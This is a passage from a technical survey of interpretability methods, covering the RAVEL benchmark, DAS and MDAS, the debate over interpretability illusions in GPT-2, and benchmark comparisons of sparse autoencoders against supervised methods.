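| Continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The same, without continent | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.875 |
| The same, without continent and language | 3/3 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five, plus elevation and year of founding | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 0.86 |

The last row assumes that the feature does not affect elevation or year of founding. Adding enough unaffected attributes would bring Iso arbitrarily close to 1.

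The list can also determine which of two features scores higher. Suppose a second country feature has a Cause score of 0.9, and the only other attribute it changes is the language. With all five attributes on the list, its Iso score is 0.8 and its Disentangle score is 0.85, higher than the first feature's 0.80. Without continent, its Iso score is 0.75 and its Disentangle score is 0.825, lower than the first feature's 0.875. An expert who leaves out the continent because the country entails it would therefore prefer a different feature from an expert who includes it.

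The effect could be larger in practice, because MDAS also uses the list in its training loss. A different list could lead MDAS to learn a different subspace, while the calculation above only rescores a fixed subspace.

The list is also a skewed sample of what a model represents. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) argues that supervised methods are biased towards simple concepts that people know how to annotate, such as tense, pronoun use and language.

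### How an intervention can create a feature

A second problem is that a method trained to separate two attributes may create a separation that the model never uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how intervening on a subspace can change the output as if it had changed a feature, but through a pathway that is normally inactive.

Their main examples involve the MLP, a small network inside each transformer layer. It computes a hidden vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden vector has 3,072 entries and the output has 768. $W_{\text{out}}$ therefore maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space to zero, so they have no effect on the output.

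Two kinds of direction in this space can combine to produce the effect. A disconnected direction takes different values on different prompts, but $W_{\text{out}}$ maps it to zero. A dormant direction could change the output, but it takes almost the same value on every prompt. Swapping either one alone does nothing. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along their sum can have an effect:

$$\mathbf{v} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disconnected}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

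The disconnected part supplies a difference between the two prompts, and the swap writes that difference along both parts, including the dormant one.

They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Replacing the base's third value with the source's gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping the component along the sum of the first two directions instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Both interventions produce the same output, but the second relies on a hidden value that is always 0 in normal operation.

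### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to predict the other name. The MLP in layer 8 had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

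They used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The middle column below measures success as the percentage fall in the logit difference. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct name's probability to the repeated name's. At 0% the swap has no effect, and above 100% the model on average assigns the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one.

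| What the swap replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

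The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the corresponding test. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction in its hidden vector with an even stronger effect, so the effect cannot depend on anything those weights had learned.

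Makelov and colleagues then turned to facts, using a larger version of GPT-2. DAS found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but these also stopped working without their disconnected part. They showed that ROME's edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction, which also depend on a disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This may be one reason why edits in RippleEdits spread so poorly, since a new answer that comes through a dormant pathway may not reach the computations that derive other facts.

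RAVEL's interventions are less exposed to this problem because they act on the residual stream. At the last token of a prompt, every later layer reads from the residual stream, so no signal at that token can bypass it. But RAVEL intervenes at the last token of a city's name, and later tokens may already have copied information about the city from earlier layers, bypassing the intervention.

### The dispute over the illusion

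Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations normally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so a faithful feature can also have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues give the example of the third hidden value of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues themselves regard as the correct feature. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that affects the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap using only the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct feature would count as illusory by that test.

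But the result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a swap along the line that the second part spans, which requires rescaling that part to length one first. The output is then 5, and the correct feature passes. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in the swap formula, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy larger. The illusory direction also passes, because everything that affects the copying network's output lies along one line. This network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

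Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "correct" and "illusory" are somewhat arbitrary in the copying network, because after a suitable rotation of the hidden values, the illusory direction takes the place of the correct one. They argue that this isn't a problem in a real transformer, because the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. So the disagreement is partly about whether the way a model is divided into components should constrain what counts as a feature.

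Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, so they consider a direction that changes 4% of answers a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about half without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three components that each shifted the logit difference by half would together change the answer.

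In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer used in training, so they recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

These objections matter for RAVEL, whose Cause score counts changed answers and whose tests use new entities or prompts. The MLP direction would have had a very low Cause score, and the directions for individual facts would probably not have carried over to new facts, so neither experiment produced an invented feature that would do well on RAVEL. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got similar numbers, with 70% of answers changed through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP.

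### What happens without the linear restriction

DAS and MDAS can only search for linear subspaces, and this restriction does much to prevent invented features. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction by replacing the rotation in DAS with an invertible function that can bend and rearrange the activation space in any way. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a function can make any network appear to implement any algorithm.

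Two of the assumptions help explain why. One is that every input has its own activation. A flexible enough function can then itself separate the country from the continent, putting each in its own coordinate, whether or not the model ever distinguishes the two. The other is that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation. The function can then also map each combination of swapped coordinates to an activation that gives the required answer.

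Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. In a task from the original DAS research, nonlinear functions reached more than 80% accuracy on interchange interventions in networks with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, such functions reached 100% in randomly initialised language models. They also succeeded with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. As a Pythia model trained, simpler functions became enough for a perfect result, so a function's complexity contains some information about the model.

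The dilemma in the title is that a linear method may miss concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly, while an unrestricted method will find any concept in any model. This also affects the causal sense of "atomic", because whether country and continent can change separately depends on which featurizers we allow. If we allow all of them, every pair of concepts is separable.

### The case for RAVEL

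Tests on new entities give the best evidence that RAVEL's separations are real. Huang and colleagues found that a linear probe predicted laureates' birth years on new prompts with 100% accuracy if the laureates were in its training set, but only 1% if they weren't. For the past tense of verbs, the figures were 100% and 0%. A probe can evidently memorise hundreds of entities one by one, so success on new prompts about the same entities is weak evidence of a general feature.

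For continents, MDAS passed the harder test, which used cities left out of its training. Swapping the continent feature changed the continent in 69.2% of cases and left the other attributes intact in 92.1%. For countries, the figures were 65.6% and 82.7%, while DAS left the other attributes intact in only 30.1%. It would be surprising to find a linear subspace that changes the continent of new cities but rarely their country if Llama2-7B always computed the continent from the country at a later layer.

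Country and language were hard to separate for all five supervised methods, which suggests that these methods can't invent separations at will.

A model may well store an entailed fact separately. Its training data contains sentences that place Paris in Europe without mentioning France, so the model could learn the continent directly. Anyone who wants to edit a city's country needs to know whether the continent will change with it, and a benchmark can't show this unless it tests whether the two can change separately.

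### Four cases and how to tell them apart

A Disentangle score shows whether a method separated two attributes, but not whether the model does. This leaves four possibilities:

| In the model | Result of the method | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separated | High | Correct |
| Separate | Not separated | Low | Missed separation |
| Not separate | Separated | High | Invented separation |
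| Not separate | Not separated | Low | Correct |

Telling the two high-scoring cases apart requires controls that RAVEL's standard tests don't include. One control is to hold out combinations of values. RAVEL divides cities at random, so a method may train on swaps between Paris and Tokyo and then be tested on Lyon and Osaka, which are in the same two countries. A stricter test would train on swaps from Japan to Germany and from Brazil to France, then test swaps from Japan to France, so training would include both countries but not that pair. A real country feature should still work on the new pair, while a subspace that had only learned the answers for particular pairs should fail.

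Another control is to apply the method to randomly initialised models. These contain no information about cities, so any success in making them give the required answers measures how well the method can write answers into a network. Huang and colleagues don't report this test for RAVEL. It would be most useful for large subspaces, since Geiger and colleagues found that even linear DAS can exceed chance in a random network if the layer is wide enough.

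Researchers could also shuffle the attributes. If each city is given a random country, a method can succeed only by memorising the cities, and it should fail on new ones. To test the relation between country and continent, researchers could instead assign whole countries to invented continents, with France and Peru in one and Japan and Kenya in another. A method could then predict a new city's invented continent from its country. If swaps of the invented continents worked as well as swaps of the real ones, success with the real ones would not be evidence of a separate continent feature.

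A low score needs different checks. If another method, or an intervention at another token or layer, separates the attributes and passes the controls above, the first method missed a separation. If every method fails, the model may store the attributes together, or they may form a single object with several dimensions, as latitude and longitude might.

The most direct evidence would be a case where the model uses one attribute without the other. Goyal and colleagues define this precisely. A concept distinguishes two kinds of behaviour if changing it alone can turn one into the other, and changing any other single concept cannot. In their example, a model predicts from short biographies whether people have a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for doctors and no for painters, but its prediction for accountants depends on their gender. Gender and occupation are separate concepts here because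 some changes in the model's behaviour require changing the gender and others require changing the occupation.

Entailed attributes are difficult for this approach because they rarely change on their own. Paris and Rome are in different countries on the same continent, but two cities on different continents are almost always in different countries too. Places such as French Guiana are among the few natural tests. If a model outputs France as the country of Cayenne, French Guiana's capital, and South America as its continent, it can't be deriving the continent from the country alone.

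A model's mistakes could provide more cases. If a model places a city in a country on the wrong continent and then names that continent, it probably derives one answer from the other. If it names the right continent anyway, it probably has separate information about the continent. RAVEL's filtering removes most of these mistakes, so this test would need the cities that Huang and colleagues left out.

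## Searching discovered dictionaries for concepts chosen by people

Researchers can also train an SAE without labels and then check whether any of its latents match concepts on an expert's list. In the first RAVEL comparison, small SAEs scored no better overall than an edit that changes nothing. Later studies used larger public SAEs and selected latents more carefully. The scores improved but stayed below those of supervised methods and were often no better than those of ordinary neurons.

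### Country and continent in GPT-2

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tests whether four public SAEs have separate latents for a city's country and its continent. OpenAI's SAE keeps only the most active latents for each token, and Joseph Bloom's has the standard design. Apollo trained the other two to preserve the language model's output, and one of these to preserve its later activations as well.

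Chaudhary and Geiger kept only the 40 cities that had one-token names and whose country and continent GPT-2 Small could output correctly after five examples. They paired each city with all 40, including itself, which gave 1,600 interventions for each attribute.

To select which latents to swap, they trained a mask with DBM, which Huang and colleagues had applied to neurons. If a latent has the value $f^{\text{base}}$ for Paris and $f^{\text{source}}$ for Tokyo, the edited value is

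$$\tilde{f} = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big)\, f^{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T)\, f^{\text{source}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $m$ for each latent and gradually lowers the temperature $T$. At $T = 1$, a latent with $m = 2$ takes 88% of its value from Tokyo. At $T = 0.1$, it takes practically all of it, while a latent with $m = -2$ keeps its value for Paris. Chaudhary and Geiger trained the same kind of mask on neurons as a baseline and used DAS as the upper reference. These are the Disentangle scores out of 100:

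| Features | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE (output) | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE (output and later layers) | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

The neuron baseline's score of about 72 probably reflects almost no separation between country and continent. When the target was the country, the mask at layer 1 swapped 89% of the neurons, and the country came out right in 96% of cases but the continent in only 46%. When the target was the continent, the mask swapped 12% of the neurons, and the country came out right in 97% of cases and the continent in 48%. Swapping everything in the first case and nothing in the second would give much the same result if a little under half of the pairs share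 a continent. The OpenAI SAE had a similar pattern at layer 1, so the fact that it matched the neurons is little evidence that it separated the two attributes.

Some of the other SAEs scored lower because they reconstruct activations poorly. When GPT-2 Small ran on the Bloom SAE's reconstruction of the layer 1 activation, with no swap, it answered only about half of the questions correctly, compared with 95% for the OpenAI SAE. For the second Apollo SAE, the figure was at most 1%. Yet interventions through that SAE gave the right country in more than 80% of cases, and it is hard to see how both figures can be correct.

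Chaudhary and Geiger conclude from the DAS scores that GPT-2 Small has separate linear subspaces for country and continent, so an SAE whose latents spanned those subspaces could have scored as well as DAS. But they split the interventions at random instead of splitting the cities, so the same cities appear in training and testing. They did this to give the SAEs the best chance, but it also makes it easier for DAS to memorise cities. The result is early and covers one small model, 40 cities and two attributes.

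### Results on larger models

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs with eight metrics, one of which adapts RAVEL. Their version covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the field, gender and country of birth of Nobel laureates. It uses the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the language model is most accurate. To select latents, they trained a mask on 7,000 interventions, half of which should change the answer and half should not, whereas Huang and colleagues had used a linear classifier. As an upper reference, they combined this mask with MDAS and got a Disentangle score of 0.87 out of 1.

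Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test at the usual levels of sparsity. These SAEs learn several nested dictionaries of different sizes at once, so they can keep a general latent alongside more specific ones. RAVEL scores were also higher for SAEs with over 400 active latents per token; the usual range is 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that sparser SAEs have to merge several concepts into one latent. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a penalty on active latents always favoured adding a compound.

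In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's metrics five times on a public SAE with about 65,000 latents for Google's Gemma-2-2B. The mean Disentangle score was 0.706 and the mean Cause score was 0.676, which implies an Iso score of about 0.74. The Disentangle score hardly varied between runs, but the Cause score varied enough that a difference of less than 0.075 between two single runs could be noise.

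Chanin also trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 metrics, including the Disentangle score, reliably distinguished the variants. The variant with the highest Cause score was different for each starting point. For some other metrics, Chanin could use artificial data with known features to check whether a higher score means a better dictionary. He could not do this for RAVEL, which needs a real language model, so nobody has validated its scores in this way, though the Disentangle score is repeatable.

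Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared SAEs with other methods instead of with each other. Part of their benchmark tests whether a method can find a variable that people have specified in advance. For RAVEL, the variables are a city's country, continent and language. The SAEs were public ones for Gemma-2-2B and for Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model, and a learned mask selected the latents. The metric is the percentage of interventions after which the model gives the required answer. An edit that changed nothing would score about 50, because half of the prompts ask about the attribute that should change. These are the results for Llama-3.1 at the best layer:

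| Features | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |

In Gemma-2-2B, latents and neurons scored about the same for continent (72 and 71) and language (59 and 58). For country, latents scored 56, neurons scored 65, and swapping the whole activation scored 57.

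Mueller and colleagues found the same ranking in multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, where they looked for a variable that stores the position of the correct answer, separately from its letter. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, DAS scored 93, neurons 84 and SAE latents 65.

Mueller and colleagues relate their results to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. It tests steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept, for instance by adding a direction to the model's activations. SAEs generally did not perform as well as simple methods on AxBench either.

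### Why supervised methods have an advantage

DAS learns its features from the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. An SAE's latents are fixed before anyone names the concept, so the researcher can only choose among them. Mueller and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that DAS performs better, and they treat it as a reference for the other methods.

DAS is much more flexible than a mask. A mask over the neurons of GPT-2 Small has 768 adjustable numbers, while a rotation of the same space has 294,528, one for each pair of dimensions. Chaudhary and Geiger had 2,240 interventions to train on. DAS can find a good subspace wherever it lies, but a mask succeeds only if the existing neurons or latents line up with the concept.

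The comparison with DAS measures how much is lost by not fitting the features to the concept. The comparison with neurons is more informative about SAEs, because SAE latents and neurons get the same mask training. If the latents were closer than neurons to the expert's concepts, they should have beaten the neurons, but in most of these tests they did not.

Extensions of DAS can score higher than DAS itself. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions. On Llama-3.1, the team's simpler method scored 89 for continent, 79 for country and 79 for language, compared with 83, 64 and 70 for ordinary DAS. Adding a small neural network during training made almost no further difference.

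These gains might mean that DAS had missed something in the model, or they might come from the extra flexibility, given what Sutter and colleagues proved about unrestricted nonlinear functions. Arad and colleagues call for more controls before anyone concludes that the new features belong to the model. Without those controls, the performance gap between an SAE and the best supervised method isn't a reliable measure of what the SAE has missed.

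### Missing, spread out or wrongly selected

An SAE may score badly on a concept because its dictionary lacks that concept, because several latents share it, or because the researcher selected the wrong latents.

Suppose a dictionary has a separate latent for each country but none for "country" in general. To make the model place Paris in Japan, one has to switch off the France latent and switch on the Japan latent. A mask that selects all the country latents can do this, but no single latent can. The dictionary therefore contains the concept of country as a group of latents, which a search for one matching latent would miss.

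Sparse probing can detect this. It trains a classifier on the $k$ latents most relevant to a concept and measures how accuracy changes with $k$. For the Gemma SAE that Chanin examined, accuracy rose from 72% with one latent to 85% with five. In a newer version with 113 datasets instead of five, it rose from 76% to 80%. So one latent often captures only part of a human-labelled concept, but how much the others add depends on the concept.

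Showing that a group of latents is complete is harder. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few latents can be enough to alter the output even if others also carry the concept. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test, because the concept disappears only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it. They trained a classifier on texts about male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to use gender as well as profession. Then they zeroed the latents most associated with gender and measured how much better the classifier became at telling professors from nurses in a balanced sample.

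This score is unreliable. Chanin found that when the test zeroed 500 latents, the score fell as the SAE trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. Researchers can't yet use it to measure how completely a group of latents captures a concept.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov examine poor feature selection in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025). They distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. A latent that activates on the names of French cities could predict the country almost perfectly even if later layers take the answer from a different latent. This could explain why swapping the latents for a city's language had almost no effect in the first RAVEL comparison.

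This explanation can't account for all the later results, because the masks in SAEBench and MIB select latents by their effect on the output. A mask can still miss the right latents, since it may have to set tens of thousands of values from a few thousand examples. But if an SAE needs a much better search than neurons need to get the same result, it has not made the concept easier to find.

To check whether a concept is missing, researchers could run DAS on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. If DAS can separate country from continent in the original activation but not in the reconstruction, the SAE has lost the information. If DAS can separate them in both but no mask over the latents can, the SAE has kept the information, but its latents don't separate the two concepts. For example, one latent might represent Paris as a whole, so swapping it would change both the country and the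 continent.

The concept may also be missing from the language model. Mueller and colleagues looked for the variable that people use when they carry the one in addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so a person carries 1 into the tens column. Replacing this 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method scored above chance on Gemma-2-2B, and the best score on Llama-3.1 was 65, from DAS. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. If a model has no such variable, an SAE without a latent for carrying might describe the model accurately.

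### Concepts that nobody listed

In all these benchmarks, researchers start with a known concept and look for it in the dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is the wrong use for SAEs. They accept that SAEs may be less effective than other methods for acting on known concepts. But supervised methods need labels for a concept, so they can't find one that nobody has thought of, such as the base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues found.

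Their evidence comes from sorting published results. The negative findings about SAEs come from tasks where the concept is an input, such as detecting or steering towards a named topic, while the positive ones come from tasks where the concept is an output. The researchers suggest that auditors could use SAEs to find unexpected concepts that bias a model, and that people studying health could use them to find concepts that predict medical outcomes. Some of the same researchers had already applied the idea in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

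This distinction explains why the benchmark results need not discourage people who use SAEs for exploration. Karvonen and colleagues concede that the metrics in their benchmark that use labelled concepts examine only a small fraction of each SAE's latents. However, a survey of successes does not count the latents that gave researchers no useful ideas, and a latent can be useful without being a basic unit. It might activate on only some examples of a concept, or on two concepts, and still give the idea to a researcher, who could then label new examples and train a better detector.

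### Checking a discovered concept

A discovered concept comes without labeled examples, so researchers have to derive predictions from its description and test those. In SAEBench's version of the usual test, a language model uses a latent's description to predict which of 14 new texts will activate the latent. Four of the texts do, and the other ten are chosen at random.

The Gemma SAE in Chanin's audit scored 0.839 on this test, but a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, because it would usually be right about the ten random texts. The test also measures only whether people or models can describe when a latent activates, so it can't show whether the language model uses the concept.

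Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B, a small open model, and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs from the trained model had only slightly higher description scores, and both sets scored far better than the raw activations. The difference was much clearer with labelled concepts, where the SAEs from the random model did about as badly as the raw activations or worse. A high description score can therefore reflect patterns in the text that remain even in an untrained network.

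An intervention is a better test of whether the language model uses the concept. A researcher could write down in advance what changing the latent should do, then test that prediction on new prompts. If a latent supposedly represents legal language, switching it off should make a contract sound less like a contract without changing the names in it. The researcher should repeat the test with other latents that are equally active, because any large change to an activation may disturb the output.

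To support a claim about the world, such as that a concept predicts a disease, a researcher has to test the latent's description without the SAE. People who have not seen the latent's activations could label new documents according to the description, and the researcher could test whether these labels predict the outcome. This requires human labels, but people add them after the discovery, so they don't determine which concepts the algorithm can find.

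### Measuring the overlap between the two lists

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) tries to combine the two approaches. It starts from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. An SAE finds directions in CLIP's image representations. The method then names each direction after the closest match in a large vocabulary supplied by people, and a classifier uses the named concepts to label images.

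Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, instead compare a discovered dictionary with a supervised one. Their supervised method is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that must first predict concepts chosen by people, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the species from those concepts alone. Like an SAE, a CBM has a list of directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_c$ and gives each a strength that can't be negative. Everything that such a list can express forms a cone:

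$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, \alpha_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + \dots + \alpha_c \mathbf{d}_c \;:\; \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_c \ge 0 \,\}$$

In two dimensions, the cone generated by the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is 0.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second, but not $(-1, 0)$.

Rocchi and colleagues ask how much of the CBM's cone lies inside the SAE's cone. For each CBM direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, they look for the best approximation $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$ that uses few latents, all with strengths of zero or more. The coverage score compares the squared lengths:

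$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \|\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2}$$

If the CBM's directions are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and we ignore the penalty for using more latents, the first approximation is exact and the second is zero, so the coverage is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$.

They add three other measures. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the CBM's concept strengths that a linear formula can predict from the latents. The F1 score compares an image's 20 most active CBM concepts with the CBM concepts closest to its 20 most active latents. The alignment score averages the similarity of the directions and the similarity of their activations.

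As a check, they compared trained SAEs with random ones. The table gives two of their six comparisons, one on bird photographs (the CUB dataset) and one on the general image collection ImageNet:

| Vision model and images | SAE | Coverage | $R^2$ | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
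| ViT, ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| ViT, ImageNet | Random | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The random SAEs had much higher coverage than the trained ones in every comparison. Random directions are spread throughout the space, so their combinations can reach most of it, including the directions of human concepts. High coverage alone is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found those concepts. Rocchi and colleagues recommend reading the four measures together, and the trained SAEs consistently did better on the other three.

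Even so, the match was loose. For bird photographs, a random SAE had an $R^2$ of 0.85, so most of the trained SAE's 0.96 did not depend on having learned good latents. The F1 scores were below 0.2 everywhere, so the most active latents seldom corresponded to the most active human concepts. The human concepts could largely be read from the latents, but usually as mixtures of latents.

Allowing more active latents in the SAE raised coverage, $R^2$ and F1 but made individual latents less similar to individual human concepts. Larger dictionaries also had higher coverage and $R^2$, with diminishing returns beyond about twice the number of dimensions. These results are for vision models, so the figures may be different for language models.

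Rocchi and colleagues treat the human concepts as a partial reference for judging whether a dictionary is plausible, rather than as the truth. They expect a good SAE to contain many other concepts.

A cone can't determine which concepts are atomic, though. In the two-dimensional example, adding $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the dictionary as a third latent would not change the cone. An expert's concept can therefore lie inside an SAE's cone and still be atomic in only one of the two lists.

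## Experiments where the concepts in the data are known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in an ordinary sentence, so it is hard to tell whether an unexpected latent is a mistake or a concept that the experts missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. They then decide which concepts each text contains, so they have a correct label for every concept. They can also raise the correlation between two concepts to see whether an SAE starts to merge them.

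Controlled text still doesn't reveal which concepts are atomic in the model. A grammar may set a sentence's tense independently of its topic, but the language model learned from other text and may represent past-tense science news as a single familiar kind of writing. To know the true features, researchers have to leave out the language model and build artificial activations from directions they choose. They can then check whether an SAE finds those directions, but the artificial activations may lack the properties that make real ones difficult to separate into features.

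### A dictionary built from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the task in which GPT-2 Small has to work out that John gave something to Mary. They described every prompt by three attributes: the name that occurs once (Mary), the name that occurs twice (John), and which of the two comes first. From these labels they built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. It approximates an activation as an average plus the vectors that apply to the prompt:

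$$\mathbf{a} \approx \bar{\mathbf{a}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{John}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{Mary first}}$$

They compared this dictionary with SAEs trained on the task's prompts and with SAEs trained on general web text, using three tests.

1. Replace the activations with the dictionary's copies and check that GPT-2 can still do the task. Then remove the copies and leave only the reconstruction errors. If the copies contained everything relevant, the model should now do as badly as if each activation were just the average.
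2. Take two prompts that differ in one attribute, and edit the first activation by removing some of its active entries and adding some from the second. A good dictionary needs few changes to produce the same effect as swapping the whole activation.
3. Check whether each entry activates on exactly those prompts that have some simple property, such as "the repeated name is John".

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, which is evidence that the three attributes capture what GPT-2 needs for this task. The SAEs trained on the task and those trained on web text both had interpretable latents but gave less control over the model. Edits needed fewer changes with the task-trained SAEs.

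Makelov and colleagues also noticed two peculiarities in the SAEs trained on the task. When two attributes both mattered, an SAE tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. They call this feature occlusion. The second was over-splitting. The order of the names has only two possible values, so two latents would be enough, but the SAEs used many more, and these had no clear interpretation.

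### Why splitting can lower the loss

Makelov and colleagues reproduced over-splitting with artificial data from two Gaussian clusters. A dictionary that split the clusters had a lower loss than the "ideal" dictionary with one latent per cluster, so over-splitting is not necessarily a failure of training.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for one order of names are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, equally often, and for the other order they are $(-3, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$. The ideal dictionary has one latent pointing right and one pointing left. At best, it reconstructs $(3, 1)$ as $(3, 0)$, with a squared error of 1 and a latent value of 3. A dictionary with four latents can point one at each activation. It reconstructs $(3, 1)$ exactly, still with only one active latent, whose value is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

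If the loss is the squared error plus the sum of the latent values ($\lambda = 1$), the ideal dictionary's loss is 4 and the split dictionary's is 3.16. If each latent can shrink a little to reduce the penalty, both losses fall by 0.25. The split dictionary still has the lower loss because the two clusters vary internally, and the extra latents describe that variation with almost no increase in the sparsity penalty.

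The variation inside a cluster might be noise or a concept that nobody labelled, so a split isn't necessarily an error. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose attributes people find natural, and that their evaluation could overlook a useful dictionary that divides the task differently. Their editing test therefore ignores what the latents mean and can choose different latents for each prompt. They also say that a dictionary that fails the interpretability test may still be useful for controlling the model, or may be interpretable in terms of other attributes. An SAE that splits the order of the names across many latents is less useful to someone who wants to edit the order, but the split alone doesn't show that the SAE has misdescribed GPT-2.

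### First letters and absorption

Spelling provides known concepts without the need for artificial text, because every word's first letter is certain. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used first letters to look for latents that fail to activate where they should.

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the language model's activations.
2. Find the latent that best predicts each letter, and add further latents if they clearly improve the prediction.
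3. List the words for which the probe recognises the letter but none of the chosen latents activates.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much every other active latent contributes to the model's answer when it has to name the first letter. If one latent contributes most and points partly in the probe's direction, it has absorbed the letter.

This is how they found that the latent for the word "short" had taken over from the latent for "starts with S". The last step connects the latent for "short" to the model's spelling, which gives some causal evidence that the letter is part of what this latent represents.

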